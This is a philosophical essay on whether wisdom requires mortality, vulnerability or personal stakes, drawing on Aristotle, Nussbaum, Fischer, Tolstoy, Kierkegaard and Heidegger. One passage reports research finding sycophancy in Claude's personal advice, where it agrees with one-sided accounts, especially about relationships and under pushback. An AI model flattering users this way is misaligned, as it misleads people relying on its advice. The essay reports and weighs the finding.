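# Does wisdom require mortality, vulnerability and something at stake in one's own life?

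## The question and its terms

Philosophers disagree about whether a being can be wise if it cannot die, cannot be harmed, or has nothing of its own at stake. On one view, wisdom belongs to creatures whose time is short and who can lose what they love, because choices matter so much only for them. On a rival view, wisdom is good judgement, no matter who or what is judging. The dispute is old, and two much-quoted sayings seem to support opposite sides.

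In Psalm 90 of the Hebrew Bible, the speaker reckons a human life at seventy years, or eighty for the strong, with trouble and sorrow even in the best of them. He then asks God, in the translation on Sefaria's *Psalms 90* page, to "Teach us to count our days rightly, that we may obtain a wise heart." Readers usually take this to mean that people who keep in mind how few days they have will live them better. But the Hebrew is harder to interpret, and according to an older commentary on OpenBible's *Psalm 90:12* page, the natural reading is that God does the counting. The speaker is asking God, in allotting such short lives, to make people know the power of his anger, so that they may bring him a wise heart. On that reading, a short life still teaches people something, but not through their counting their own days.

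The other saying is by Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. In Part IV, Proposition 67 of the *Ethics* (Project Gutenberg's English translation), he says that a free man thinks of death less than of anything else, and that "his wisdom is a meditation not of death but of life." By a free man Spinoza meant someone who lives by reason. He argues that people who do good only to avoid evil act from fear rather than reason, while people who live by reason pursue good things directly and so have no occasion to dwell on death. He gives the example of a sick man who forces down food he dislikes because he is afraid of dying, and a healthy man who enjoys his dinner and gets more out of life that way.

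Klein's *Spinozan Meditations on Life and Death* (2021) ties the proposition to Spinoza's theory of knowledge. When we imagine things, we picture them in time, and so we form images of our own end. When we reason, we understand things without relation to time, and a mind occupied with this has no attention left for death. Klein also stresses that nobody reaches this state completely. Spinoza thought that no one is born free and that outside forces will always be stronger than any human being, so people meditate partly on life and partly on death.

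The two sayings clash less than they seem to. Both concern people who will die, and they differ over whether thinking about death helps. Neither settles whether a being that will never die could be wise. Spinoza's free man still has something to lose, since in the proof he strives to preserve his own being and seeks his own true advantage. Things can go well or badly for him even though he doesn't think about death. "Wisdom needs death" therefore combines several claims, and separating them requires some definitions.

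### Practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as a settled ability to reason truly about what is good or bad for human beings, and to act on it. Someone who has it deliberates well about the good life as a whole, not just about parts of it such as health or strength. Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particular facts. A man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but can't tell which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than a man who simply knows that chicken is good for people. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at achieving any goal, good or bad. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because wickedness distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing.

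A short modern formula for the same thing is knowing what matters, why it matters and how to achieve it. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whose conditions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), adds an item: wise people must also know how they themselves stand in relation to what is good. (Psychologists have models of their own, many of which give a large part to reflection.)

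Some of these wordings favour one side of the dispute from the start. Aristotle's wise man deliberates about what is good *for himself*, and Aristotle credited even some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. A definition based on his account already assumes that a wise being has a life of its own. Unless another sense is stated, "wisdom" here means practical wisdom in a more neutral sense, the ability to judge well what matters and what to do in particular situations.

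Theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) is deep knowledge of how things fundamentally are. Aristotle said Thales and Anaxagoras had only this kind of wisdom, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but did not know what was good for them.

### Mortality, vulnerability, stakes and caring

Mortality means being certain to die or to end for good. Vulnerability means being open to harm or loss, whether or not one can die. An agent has stakes of its own when outcomes can go well or badly for it. Caring means being moved by how things turn out, in a way that shapes what one notices and does. Philosophers dispute whether caring requires feeling.

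Mortality, vulnerability and having something at stake do not always occur together. A woman who cannot die but whose daughter can is immortal yet vulnerable, since she can lose her daughter and one day will. If two strangers ask her to settle a quarrel over the boundary between their farms, she is still vulnerable, but she has no stake in the decision because the outcome cannot make her own life better or worse. When her daughter dies, she sinks so low that she no longer cares what happens to her, though she still has plenty at stake because her own life is going badly.

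Mortality without vulnerability is harder to picture. A person would have to be certain to die painlessly at a fixed time and be immune to injury and loss until then. Even that person would be invulnerable only if death is not itself a harm, which philosophers have debated since Epicurus.

It is hard to say whether someone can care about an outcome without having a stake in it. Suppose a woman with no stake in a land dispute between farmers comes to care a good deal about which of them gets the land. Perhaps she now has a stake, because she will be sorry if the wrong one gets it. Some philosophers would say that caring about something just means that it can disappoint you. If so, anything that cares is vulnerable, and an argument that wisdom requires caring would also be an argument that it requires vulnerability. But if caring can consist of steady attention and action on someone else's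 behalf, with no hurt when things go wrong, the argument would not establish that wisdom requires vulnerability. Neither view of caring implies that wisdom requires mortality.

Existentialist writers also use the word "finitude" for the limits of a life, above all its limited time. The word covers more than death. For example, someone who marries one person and so gives up a life with another has run into a limit, whatever their age.

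### Four ways of being required

The word "required" also needs defining. A feature may be required because it is part of what wisdom is. A duet requires two players in this sense, and one pianist can't play it alone, however skilled. Aristotle's claim that the wise must be good is of this sort. On his view, a wicked man with excellent judgement about means is merely clever, and not wise at all.

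A feature may instead be part of how people acquire wisdom, rather than part of wisdom itself. Most children learn to ride a bicycle by falling off it, but a child who learned without falling would ride just as well. Aristotle observed that young men can be good at geometry but that nobody expects to find a young man with practical wisdom. He explained that wisdom needs familiarity with particulars, which comes only with time. This is an argument for long experience, which an immortal could also have. Jason Baehr argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, that suffering can help a humble person towards wisdom. His argument also concerns how people acquire wisdom, but it is about vulnerability rather than death, and he makes a weaker claim than that suffering is necessary.

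Alternatively, a person may need the feature as a guide while making a judgement. For example, a cook tastes the soup as she salts it. If she loses her sense of taste, she still knows all her recipes, but her soup gets worse unless she finds a substitute, such as weighing the salt.

Last, one of these features may give an adviser the standing to be listened to. If a colleague with a permanent job urges temporary staff to go on strike, they may want to know what he would lose by it, even if his reasoning is faultless.

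One way to tell which of these an argument supports is to imagine someone who is already wise losing the feature. If it was only her route to wisdom, nothing changes. If it was her guide, her judgement should get worse, and other people could in principle notice. If it gave her standing, she judges as well as ever, but others have less reason to listen to her. If it was part of what wisdom is, she stops being wise even though all her judgements stay the same. This last claim is by far the strongest of the four, and evidence about how people become wise cannot establish it.

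On its familiar reading, the Psalm is about how a person becomes wise, since the speaker wants to count days in order to *obtain* a wise heart. Spinoza objects that fear of death is a bad guide. Both could be right, because a person might become wise by counting her days and, once wise, stop thinking about them.

### Living wisely and advising wisely

Judging well for oneself is a different achievement from judging well for somebody else, as Aristotle noticed. He wrote that practical wisdom prescribes what to do, while what he called "understanding" is only the ability to judge soundly what another person says about practical matters. He also considered why anyone should become wise when they could obey people who already are, as the sick follow a doctor without studying medicine. Part of his answer was that to be good, one must choose the act oneself and for its own sake. A person who follows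 advice can do the right thing without choosing it in that way.

Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, suggests that a person can be wise without wanting or valuing a good life. In his example, a wise man takes a drug that cures an otherwise fatal illness but leaves him so deeply depressed that he no longer wants or values such a life. He still knows how to live well, and may still give good advice to visitors who prod him. Whitcomb thinks it would be unfair to tell this man that the drug had destroyed his wisdom. He extends the point to Mephistopheles, the devil of the Faust story, who knows which advice will ruin Faust and so presumably knows which advice would make Faust's life go well.

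Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a wise person in that state would still live as well as she could and try to get help; if she truly didn't care at all, she would be very knowledgeable but not wise. The disagreement depends largely on whether wisdom is a kind of knowledge, which can outlast a change of mood, or a virtue, which has to show in how someone lives. The example is also limited because Whitcomb's sage learned how to live while he still cared about living. If his wisdom survives, then caring is not part of wisdom, but he may well have needed to care in order to become wise.

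Conversely, many people live well but are bad at explaining how. A good adviser also need not have a personal stake in the result. A divorce lawyer works from what her client stands to lose, such as the house or weekends with the children. These are borrowed stakes, outcomes that can go well or badly for other people, whose concerns guide the adviser. Whether borrowed stakes are enough for wise advice is a separate question from whether someone could live wisely with no other kind.

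For most of history this question had little practical importance, because every adviser was a mortal human whose own life could go wrong. Now people also take personal decisions to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and usually trained further to be helpful. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's model, from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. Health and wellness made up 27% of these guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Some people said they used an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Claude's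 users are not representative of the public, and the transcripts cannot establish what people did afterwards.

The researchers also measured sycophancy in the advice, meaning excessive agreement with whatever the person already thinks. An automated grader found it in 9% of the guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude would, for instance, agree that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It was also twice as common when people pushed back (18% against 9%). Someone who thinks wisdom needs stakes might expect this from an adviser with nothing to lose. Anthropic guesses instead that it happens because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side of the story. Human friends also flatter one another, often because they have a friendship to lose, so the percentages don't support either explanation over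 the other.

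## Odysseus refuses immortality: Nussbaum's argument from the virtues

In the fifth book of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal. She has kept him on her island for seven years, and he spends his days on the shore, crying and looking out to sea. When Zeus orders her to release him, she tries once more to change his mind. She tells him that if he knew what troubles lay ahead, he would stay with her and never die, and that surely his wife can't compare with a goddess. Odysseus agrees that Penelope is mortal and less beautiful than Calypso, but he still wants to go home. If some god wrecks him at sea, he will bear it, as he has borne much already.

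The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum opens "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), with this scene. She thinks readers want Odysseus to leave, even though he is turning down something people have always longed for. She argues that the love and courage they admire in him belong to a life with limits, and that he would have little use for them on Calypso's island. She still thinks it is reasonable to fear death and to push against human limits, as long as people look for excellence within a human life and don't try to exchange it for another kind of life.

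The scene is ambiguous as evidence about death, though. To accept Calypso's offer of agelessness, Odysseus would have to give up his wife, his son and Ithaca. Homer doesn't tell us what he would have said if Penelope and Telemachus could have lived for ever too. Calypso is also vulnerable to loss, even though she is immortal. When Hermes brings Zeus's order to release Odysseus, she complains bitterly that the gods begrudge goddesses their mortal lovers, and then she loses him.

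### Goods that luck can destroy

Nussbaum had made her case for vulnerability in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), a study of Greek tragedy, Plato and Aristotle. The classicist Bernard Knox explains in The New York Review of Books that her subject is the Greek hope of using reason to make a good human life safe from luck. Luck (*tuche*) means whatever happens to a person rather than what the person does, and it needn't be random. It can take away friends, family, property and a place in a community. Nussbaum argues that some of these are part of living well, not merely aids to it. A life that luck couldn't damage would therefore have to do without them.

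Nussbaum's main example is friendship. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* distinguishes several reasons that Aristotle gave for having friends. Friends offer advice and correction, which a person could also get elsewhere. They help people know themselves, because it is easier to see one's own character in a friend than by looking inward. And nobody would choose to live alone, even with every other good thing, which Nussbaum takes to show that friendship is itself part of the good life. The point about self-knowledge bears most directly on wisdom. If a woman can find out what she is like only through her friends, who can die or fall out with her, then her judgement depends on something she can lose. But the scholar John Cooper, whom the essay quotes, says that if someone could get the same results without friends, Aristotle gives them no strong reason to make any.

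Nussbaum also thinks that feeling a loss is part of seeing a situation correctly. Her example is Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, in which the Greek fleet is stuck at Aulis without wind, and the gods demand that Agamemnon, its commander, sacrifice his daughter before it can sail to Troy. He has a duty to the expedition and a duty to his child, and he asks, "Which of these is without evils?" In *Martha Nussbaum*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, she said that he pretty clearly has to make the sacrifice. His mistake comes afterwards, when he says it may all be for the best, as if choosing correctly meant that nothing was wrong. She gave Moyers a smaller example from her own life, a work meeting that clashes with her child's school play. Someone who ranks the two, goes to the meeting and then doesn't care at all about missing the play is callous, she thinks, and hasn't understood what it is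 to love someone.

The pain doesn't change the decision here. An unfeeling Agamemnon would also have killed his daughter, and an unfeeling mother could also have gone to the meeting. But they would fail to see that the other claim still holds after they have decided against it. Seeing this can have practical consequences, because a person who recognises the conflict can go on to ask, as Nussbaum suggests, how institutions could make such conflicts rarer. So the example gives good support to the view that a wise person must recognise what is being lost, but less to the view that the recognition must hurt, which the Stoics denied.

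Knox describes a case in which pain clearly does affect judgement. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Creon, the ruler of Thebes, refuses to let anyone bury his nephew, who attacked the city. Antigone, Creon's son Haemon and the prophet Tiresias all argue with him, and he dismisses each of them. Only grief at Haemon's death makes him see what he has ignored. Nussbaum takes this to show that people can learn through emotion what argument failed to teach them. But Haemon and Tiresias had given Creon sound advice before the disaster, so they knew the truth without first suffering as he did.

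Plato, as Nussbaum reads him, wanted to make people safe from this kind of grief. He proposed measuring all goods on a single scale, so that giving something up would only mean trading a smaller amount of one thing for a larger amount of the same thing, and nothing lost would be irreplaceable. He also proposed devoting one's life to contemplating eternal truths, which cannot die or leave. His model is Socrates, who in the *Symposium* seems not to notice cold or tiredness and turns down the beautiful Alcibiades. Nussbaum compares this Socrates to a stone. She prefers the poet Pindar's image of human excellence as a young plant, which needs food from outside and can die without it. A person can become safer by ceasing to love particular people, but she then loses what she wanted to protect.

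White (1988), in *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, thinks Nussbaum misdescribes Plato. He says she confuses things that are good in all circumstances with things that nobody can take away. Feeding the hungry, for instance, might be good in all circumstances, but bad luck could still end it. Plato thought philosophy was good in itself but hard to acquire and easy to lose. He worried that even watching tragedies could corrupt good people.

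White's distinction is also a problem for Nussbaum's own view. We can lose our friends, but it doesn't follow that friendship is good *because* we can lose it. Nussbaum claims something close to this in a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, where she finds a beauty in loving someone despite love's instability that a completely reliable love would lack. She may be right about beauty, but a person whose friendships could never fail might judge just as well what her friends needed.

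Vulnerability can also ruin a person's judgement. Nussbaum told Moyers that Euripides' *Hecuba* is the story she lies awake thinking about. Hecuba, queen of Troy, loses her city, her husband and most of her children, and remains morally steady. Then she finds that the friend she trusted with her youngest son has murdered him for his money. She concludes that she can trust nothing, lives only for revenge and puts out the friend's eyes. Nussbaum insists that this happens to Hecuba because she was good, since a more guarded woman would not have trusted a friend so completely. If she is right, the vulnerability that opens people to love and friendship can also destroy the character that Aristotle thinks wisdom depends on.

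### The virtues, one by one

None of the arguments so far requires anyone to die. In the same passage on the instability of love, Nussbaum wrote: "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage." She made a stronger claim in "Mortal Immortals", the sixth chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). The chapter discusses the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that people shouldn't fear death and compared life to a banquet, which has a natural end. From this comparison, Nussbaum argues that people's whole sense of what matters is inseparable from the limited time they have to live. If they became immortal, she thinks, friendship, love, justice and the virtues would cease to exist in any form we know.

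She has support from Aristotle, who asks in Book X, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* which virtuous acts we could sensibly attribute to the gods. He thinks it absurd to imagine them making contracts, returning deposits or bravely facing danger. They have nobody to give money to, and praising them for resisting bad appetites would be tasteless, since they have none. He concludes that the gods must spend their time in contemplation, which he considers the best life there is, and he urges humans to share in it as far as they can. Nussbaum accepts his description of the gods but disagrees that humans should aspire to their life.

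The philosopher John Martin Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replied that the virtues of immortals might look much like our own. He didn't think the matter was clear, and he granted that the details of our activities would change, but he doubted that the activities themselves would change beyond recognition.

Fischer begins with courage, which Nussbaum describes as "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death". The Greek gods can feel pain, but she says they face it with only a "pale simulacrum" of courage. Fischer answers that people who couldn't die would still risk horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin and separation from those they love. Standing up to these would be courage, or something very like it. This seems right, since a woman who speaks out knowing that the police will torture her is brave whether or not they can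 kill her. Nussbaum's own 1986 wording, which includes "serious damage", covers her case.

Even if courage did need death, it would need only the possibility of death. *Facing Death*, a University of Cape Town thesis, distinguishes a being that cannot die from one that can die but doesn't have to. Someone who never ages or falls ill but could drown isn't mortal in the sense used here, because she isn't certain to die. Yet when she jumps into a river to save a child, she risks her life, and she may have far more of it to lose than we do.

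Nussbaum describes moderation as the management of appetite by a creature that excess can make ill and eventually kill. Fischer doesn't reply separately on this virtue and says only that the other virtues may be like courage. But his point is easy to extend. An immortal whom drink couldn't make ill could still humiliate his children and lose his friends by drinking, so he would have reason to drink less. In *And All Shall Be Changed*, Marshall Bierson asks what use the virtues would be to resurrected Christians in paradise. He supports Nussbaum's side with the point that moderation matters less in a world without temptations, but immortality by itself wouldn't remove temptation.

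Nussbaum argues that people care so much about the just distribution of food and other resources because they need them to stay alive. If they didn't, fair shares would matter about as much as they do in a game. Fischer replies that people who were sure to go on living might still need a just distribution to live decently. An immortal whom others deprived of food might suffer the serious harm of endless hunger.

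Bierson also points out that Nussbaum discusses only the distribution of goods within a community, which Thomas Aquinas distinguished from justice in dealings between individuals, such as keeping promises. Here too Bierson thinks death makes a difference, but one of degree. Dying parents must rely on other people's promises to look after their children. Immortals would not need promises of that kind, but they could still let one another down in many other ways.

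Nussbaum treats generosity together with justice, as sharing what people need to live, and Fischer again has no separate answer. Bierson's examples suggest that generosity depends on having limited means. In Luke's gospel, a poor widow who gives two small coins is more generous than the rich people who give far more, because she has so little left. Someone with infinite money, Bierson's "infinitillionaire", could never be financially generous, even if he were going to die next week, because no gift would leave him with less. An immortal with only one coat, however, could give it away and be cold. Bierson also notes that virtue shows in what people enjoy. When a friend is promoted, a generous person is pleased and an envious one turns bitter, though nobody is in need or danger.

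Nussbaum's remaining example is the love of parents. If children could survive and grow without their parents, she argues, family ties would become more "optional" and "playful", like those of Homer's gods. Fischer answers that parents would still have to protect their children from physical and psychological damage, and that both would suffer if the parents failed. Homer's gods also aren't always playful about their children. The sea goddess Thetis, though immortal herself, grieves for her son Achilles because he is mortal and she knows he will soon be killed.

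In most of these cases the need belongs to somebody else. A just judge doesn't have to be hungry, and a generous man gives because the other person is cold. Aristotle and Nussbaum both imagine societies made up entirely of immortals, where nobody has urgent needs. An immortal living among mortals would be surrounded by people who could starve, and would have as many occasions for justice and generosity as anyone. Calypso herself took in Odysseus when he was shipwrecked, and she later gave him food and clothes and the tools to build a raft. (She isn't a perfect model, since she also kept him there against his will.)

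Nussbaum also argues, more generally, that people pursue many things so intensely because they know they can't do them indefinitely many times. Fischer thinks the fear of failure would be enough to sustain that intensity in an immortal life. A failed marriage would still bring pain and disappointment, which might last much longer than in a mortal life. He also gives the light-hearted example of a philosopher who wants to publish in a leading journal. Acceptance could still matter to someone with endless time to write, because the journals would be as hard to get into as ever, rejections could pile up without limit, and colleagues might ask why someone so old had published only once. Bernard Williams used the story of Elina Makropulos to raise the larger problem of whether anyone could keep caring for ever.

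### Nussbaum's second thoughts

Nussbaum replied to her critics in *Reply to papers in symposium on Nussbaum, the therapy of desire* (1999), published in the same issue as Fischer's piece. She returned to the subject in "The Damage of Death" (2013), by which time she had revised her views on two points.

Epicurus argued that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because nobody is left for it to be bad for. Thomas Nagel replied that a man can be harmed by a betrayal he never discovers. In 1994 Nussbaum already thought Epicurus was mistaken, but Nagel's reply didn't convince her, because the betrayed man still exists and could in principle find out. Fischer offered her a case in which your daughter dies in an accident in the Himalayas, far from any means of communication, and five minutes later you die of a heart attack at home. You couldn't have learned of her death, but Fischer thinks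 something terrible had already happened to you before you died. If so, people are vulnerable to harms they will never feel.

In a review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, which contains Nussbaum's essay, Eldon Soifer (2017) reports that she now rejects Epicurus's view on slightly different grounds and partly credits Fischer for the change. She still thinks it matters whether there is a person who could have had the experience. She also repeats her earlier suggestion that a life has a shape like a story's, which death can spoil by interrupting it. According to the collection's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that most deaths are bad for people because they interrupt projects those people cherish.

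The other change concerns immortality. According to Soifer, the 2013 essay includes a critique of the views of "a younger Martha". In *Chicago's Best Ideas*, the announcement of a lecture on very long lives, Nussbaum uses a similar name for her 1994 self and calls her earlier attempt to reconcile people to short lives flawed. The argument from the virtues was a large part of that attempt, so she has apparently given up the argument, at least as a consolation for dying.

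She prefers another argument from Lucretius, that the old have to make room for the young. According to the thesis *Facing Death*, she thinks it would be unjust if only a few people could live for ever. If everyone could, the world would soon be overcrowded unless people stopped having children. They would then lose the relationships between generations from which they had themselves benefited, and Nussbaum calls people who would choose this "parasites". *Facing Death* replies that if everyone had the option but few wanted it, there would be no unfairness and not much crowding. David Benatar imagines an elixir that makes its users sterile, so that each person chooses between endless life and having children.

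This debate is about whether immortality would be fair or worth having, so it bears on wisdom only indirectly. Someone who clung to life at the expense of everyone else's children might be unjust, and Aristotle would call her unwise for that reason. But the fault would lie in her choice, and a mortal who hoarded food in a famine would have the same fault.

### From virtue to wisdom

Nussbaum's list leaves out prudence, the traditional name for practical wisdom. Bierson thinks this is because immortals could clearly have it, since they too can make better or worse choices. To get from her argument to a conclusion about wisdom, one has to add a premise from Book VI, chapter 13 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that nobody can be practically wise without being good:

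1. Practical wisdom requires the virtues of character.
2. The virtues of character require need and risk.
3. Therefore, practical wisdom requires need and risk.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether it concerns mortality depends on what kind of risk the virtues require.

Aristotle's reason for the first premise is that virtue makes people aim at the right things, while practical wisdom finds the way to achieve them. Someone who agrees with Whitcomb that even a devil could know how to live well will reject the premise. But it causes trouble even for people who accept it. Aristotle says that whoever has practical wisdom has all the virtues, and that a poor man can't be magnificent because he doesn't have large sums to spend well. Together these claims imply that the poor can't be wise, which few people would accept. The obvious repair is to require only the virtues that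 a person's circumstances call for, or a readiness to act well if circumstances change. An immortal who never faces death can then be wise without courage in battle, just as a poor man can be wise without magnificence.

The argument has another gap. Part of Aristotle's case is that vice distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing, as when cowards overrate danger or gluttons overrate food. A being with no fear and no appetite wouldn't make these mistakes, so it wouldn't need courage and moderation to correct them. Nussbaum could reply that virtue also involves caring about the right things. A being that feared nothing might have an accurate view of danger and still not see why anyone should be kept out of it. This is a serious reply, but it shifts the argument from risk to caring, where the question is whether one can care about something without being open to hurt.

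Bierson's main objection to the second premise is that someone can have a virtue without using it. Plenty of people who never meet serious danger would behave well if they did, and we can call them brave. The same could be true of a god. Bierson concedes that people may need to act bravely in order to *become* brave, in which case beings who had always been safe could never acquire courage. Even on that view, someone who had become brave by facing danger could stay brave after the danger had passed.

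He does think that virtues lose much of their value when less is at stake. People care more about the wisdom of a president than about the wisdom of the child who rakes their leaves, because a president's mistakes can do far more damage. But this shows only where wisdom is most useful. Someone can still be wise when nothing is at stake, just as a good chess player is still good at chess when nothing depends on the game.

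Nussbaum's argument is about human virtues. In *The Fragility of Goodness* she reads Aristotle as saying that if I wished for a godlike, solitary life, I would be wishing for somebody else to exist in my place, since I am by nature a social creature. Fischer aims to show only that immortal humans would have values recognisably like ours. Neither argument settles whether a being that was never human would need human virtues to judge well.

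Suppose Odysseus was wise and accepted Calypso's offer of immortality. The next morning he cannot die, but he still knows how to judge a stranger, and he can still be lonely or ashamed. Back in Ithaca, his wife's suitors are still plotting to murder Telemachus. It is hard to think of a judgement he would now get wrong because he is immortal. He may get worse over the centuries if he stops caring about anything, but the argument from the virtues doesn't show that he would. On this evidence, wisdom neither includes mortality nor needs it to guide judgement, though having once been mortal may have helped Odysseus become wise.

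Now suppose that Calypso also made him unable to lose anything that matters to him. If the suitors killed Telemachus, he would know that his son was dead and be no worse off. Nussbaum would say that such a man no longer understands what a son is, and many parents would agree, but a Stoic would say that he understands it perfectly well. This argument, which draws on what she says about Agamemnon, is her best case for vulnerability. Her list of virtues shows only that justice, generosity and parental love need somebody whose life can go badly, and that person doesn't have to be the wise one.

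## Ivan Ilyich: whether facing one's own death makes a person wise

Odysseus had lived as a mortal for decades before Calypso offered him immortality, and that may be how he became wise. In Leo Tolstoy's 1886 novella *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a man learns how to live only when he is dying. The University of Minnesota publishes it online as *An English Translation of “The Death of Ivan Ilich”*.

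Ivan Ilyich is a Russian judge with a good career and an unhappy marriage. When he was a young man, his watch-chain carried a medallion inscribed "look to the end" in Latin. In his forties he knocks his side while putting up a curtain, falls ill and slowly realises he won't recover. He remembers an argument from a logic textbook: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. He has always accepted this about Caius. But Caius never smelled the striped leather ball that Ivan loved as a little boy, and Ivan can't believe the argument applies to him too.

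His colleagues have the same trouble. One of them, Peter Ivanovich, goes to see the body and hears from the widow that Ivan screamed for three days. He is briefly terrified that this could happen to him, but then reflects that it has happened to Ivan and not to him, and he leaves in time to join a card game. Evidently a person can wear a reminder of death, or stand next to a corpse, without learning anything from it.

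Dying doesn't make Ivan wise at first either. In court he gets confused and makes mistakes. When it occurs to him that he may not have lived as he should, he dismisses the idea because he thinks he did everything properly. Weeks later, looking at the sleepy face of Gerasim, the young servant who sits up with him, he asks himself, "What if my whole life has been wrong?" He tries to defend it and finds nothing to defend. Shortly before the end, his son kisses his hand. Ivan feels sorry for the boy and for his wife, tries to ask their forgiveness, and is no longer afraid.

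Gerasim never needed any of this. He is young and healthy, and he is the only adult in the house who doesn't pretend that Ivan will get better. "We shall all of us die," he says, "so why should I grudge a little trouble?" If anyone in the story is wise, he is. So the story gives better support to the idea that people should live in the knowledge that they will die than to the idea that they have to be dying. (It is also fiction, and Tolstoy decided that Ivan's last judgement on his life would be the true one.)

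### Kierkegaard at the graveside

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard had described this way of living in "At a Graveside" (1845), a discourse for an imaginary funeral. The dead man did his job and lived happily with his wife and son, and hardly anyone noticed when he died. Stewart (2024) explains in *Kierkegaard's Form of Writing and Use of Socrates in "At a Graveside"* that Kierkegaard uses the occasion to distinguish "mood" from "earnestness". Mourners may feel sorrow, dread or longing, but these are passing moods. Kierkegaard says this even of a parent's grief for a child, since the parent is still thinking about somebody else's death. Earnestness begins when someone thinks that she herself will die and that nothing can then be added to her life, a thought nobody else can have for her.

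Kierkegaard calls death a teacher, and one of its lessons is about time. Death makes time scarce, so each day becomes more valuable, just as a merchant's goods rise in price when they are scarce. People also don't know how much time they have, which is a reason not to put things off. Kierkegaard borrows a story about a youth who dreams on New Year's Eve that he is old and has wasted his life, and wakes up in time to change it. A person who thinks earnestly about death does deliberately what the youth did by accident. In *Death as a Teacher of Love*, Höfer finds another lesson in Kierkegaard, that thinking about death can help people love their neighbours by showing them that all are equal before God.

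The argument about scarcity has two weaknesses. One is that death isn't the only thing that makes time scarce. An immortal mother whose daughter will die next year has very little time with her, and she has every reason to treat each day as precious. (Davies, who argues in *Thinking the Human(ities) in the Age of AI* that chatbots can't judge what is worth knowing until they can die, faces the same difficulty.)

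The other weakness is that a person can know that her time is valuable without knowing what to do with it. Kierkegaard saw this. He says that the thought of death leads the sensual person to eat and drink, since tomorrow we die, and he condemns this as a cowardly lust for life. But he thinks it is a mistake because it leaves out God, and he was writing for readers who already believed. According to David Law's *Learning to Face Death Earnestly*, Kierkegaard thought that people can live meaningful and worthwhile lives only by learning to face death in this way. Readers without his faith would need another account of what to do with their time.

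### Heidegger's being-toward-death

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger says that philosophers can learn more from Kierkegaard's devotional writings than from most of his theoretical ones. He kept the idea that each person must face her own death but left out the religion. He also cites Tolstoy's novella in a one-sentence footnote, as a portrayal of how the comfortable thought that "someone dies" breaks down. Repin, in *Being-Toward-Death in Tolstoj's The Death of Ivan Il'ič*, takes the footnote as a sign that Heidegger thought Tolstoy had understood the question.

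Heidegger uses "being-toward-death" to mean a way of living with the possibility that one will have no more possibilities. The term doesn't refer to the event that ends a life, which he calls "demise", or to brooding about when and how that event will come. Everybody lives with this possibility somehow, from the beginning, and most people do so by evading it.

People avoid facing their own death by saying that "one dies", which everybody accepts because "one" is nobody in particular. They add that it won't happen just yet. They tell a dying man that he will soon recover, and Heidegger thinks they are calming themselves as much as him. People also take up careers, opinions and amusements because that is what one does, and they don't notice that they never chose them. Tolstoy says Ivan took his duty to be whatever those in authority considered it to be.

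Heidegger then describes what people would see if they stopped looking away:

- Death is one's own. A colleague can take over Ivan's cases, but nobody can do his dying for him.
- It throws a person back on herself. The people and things she usually relies on can't help her with it.
- She can't get past it. There is no later stage of life in which to put things right.
- It is certain, and for each person this is more than a generalisation from the fact that everyone so far has died.
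- Its time is indefinite. It could come at any moment, which is exactly what people hide from themselves by saying "not yet".

Heidegger calls living with all this in view "anticipation". He distinguishes it from expecting death, because someone who expects an event already pictures it as a fact and works out how to deal with it. In anticipation, death remains a possibility, and the person gets on with her life. She feels anxiety, which for Heidegger differs from fear because it isn't about any particular threat.

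Facing her death is supposed to show her which possibilities are her own. Until then, possibilities have come to her more or less by accident, and other people have already ranked them. Her death is a possibility that nobody else can take over. When she faces it, she realises that her whole life is hers in the same way, whether or not she has ever taken charge of it. She also sees that she will have to give up everything she has become, so she can hold her present roles less tightly and ask whether she would choose them. She may well keep most of them, since Heidegger says that her world doesn't gain new contents and that she doesn't replace the people around her. If Ivan had faced his death this way at thirty, he might have remained a judge, but because he wanted to be one.

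Scholars disagree about how much Heidegger's account of death concerns mortality. Thomson (2024), in *Death and Demise in Being and Time*, divides them into two camps. The larger camp thinks Heidegger means roughly what everyone else means by "death". The smaller thinks he means the collapse of the world in which a person's projects make sense, as happens in some depressions. Thomson thinks the smaller camp is closer to the truth, but he argues that Heidegger's "death" is still connected with the ordinary kind. One critic objected that death can't be something a person lives through.

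An immortal weaver whose city, trade and language had all disappeared might no longer know how to go on being who she was. If that is what Heidegger means by death, she can face it as well as anyone, and his argument shows at most that people need to be vulnerable, not that they need to be mortal.

### Sartre's objection

Jean-Paul Sartre denied that death has any such role. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he compares us to a condemned man who prepares to be brave on the scaffold and then dies of flu. He argues that death comes from outside and interrupts what people are doing, so they can't plan it as the final chord of a melody. He calls it "nothing other than the given" (quoted in That Which's *Sartre on Death in Being and Nothingness*) and considers it as absurd as our birth. He also thinks death leaves other people to decide what a life amounted to. "To be dead is to be prey for the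 living," he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*). Ivan's colleagues are an example, since they are already working out who will get his job.

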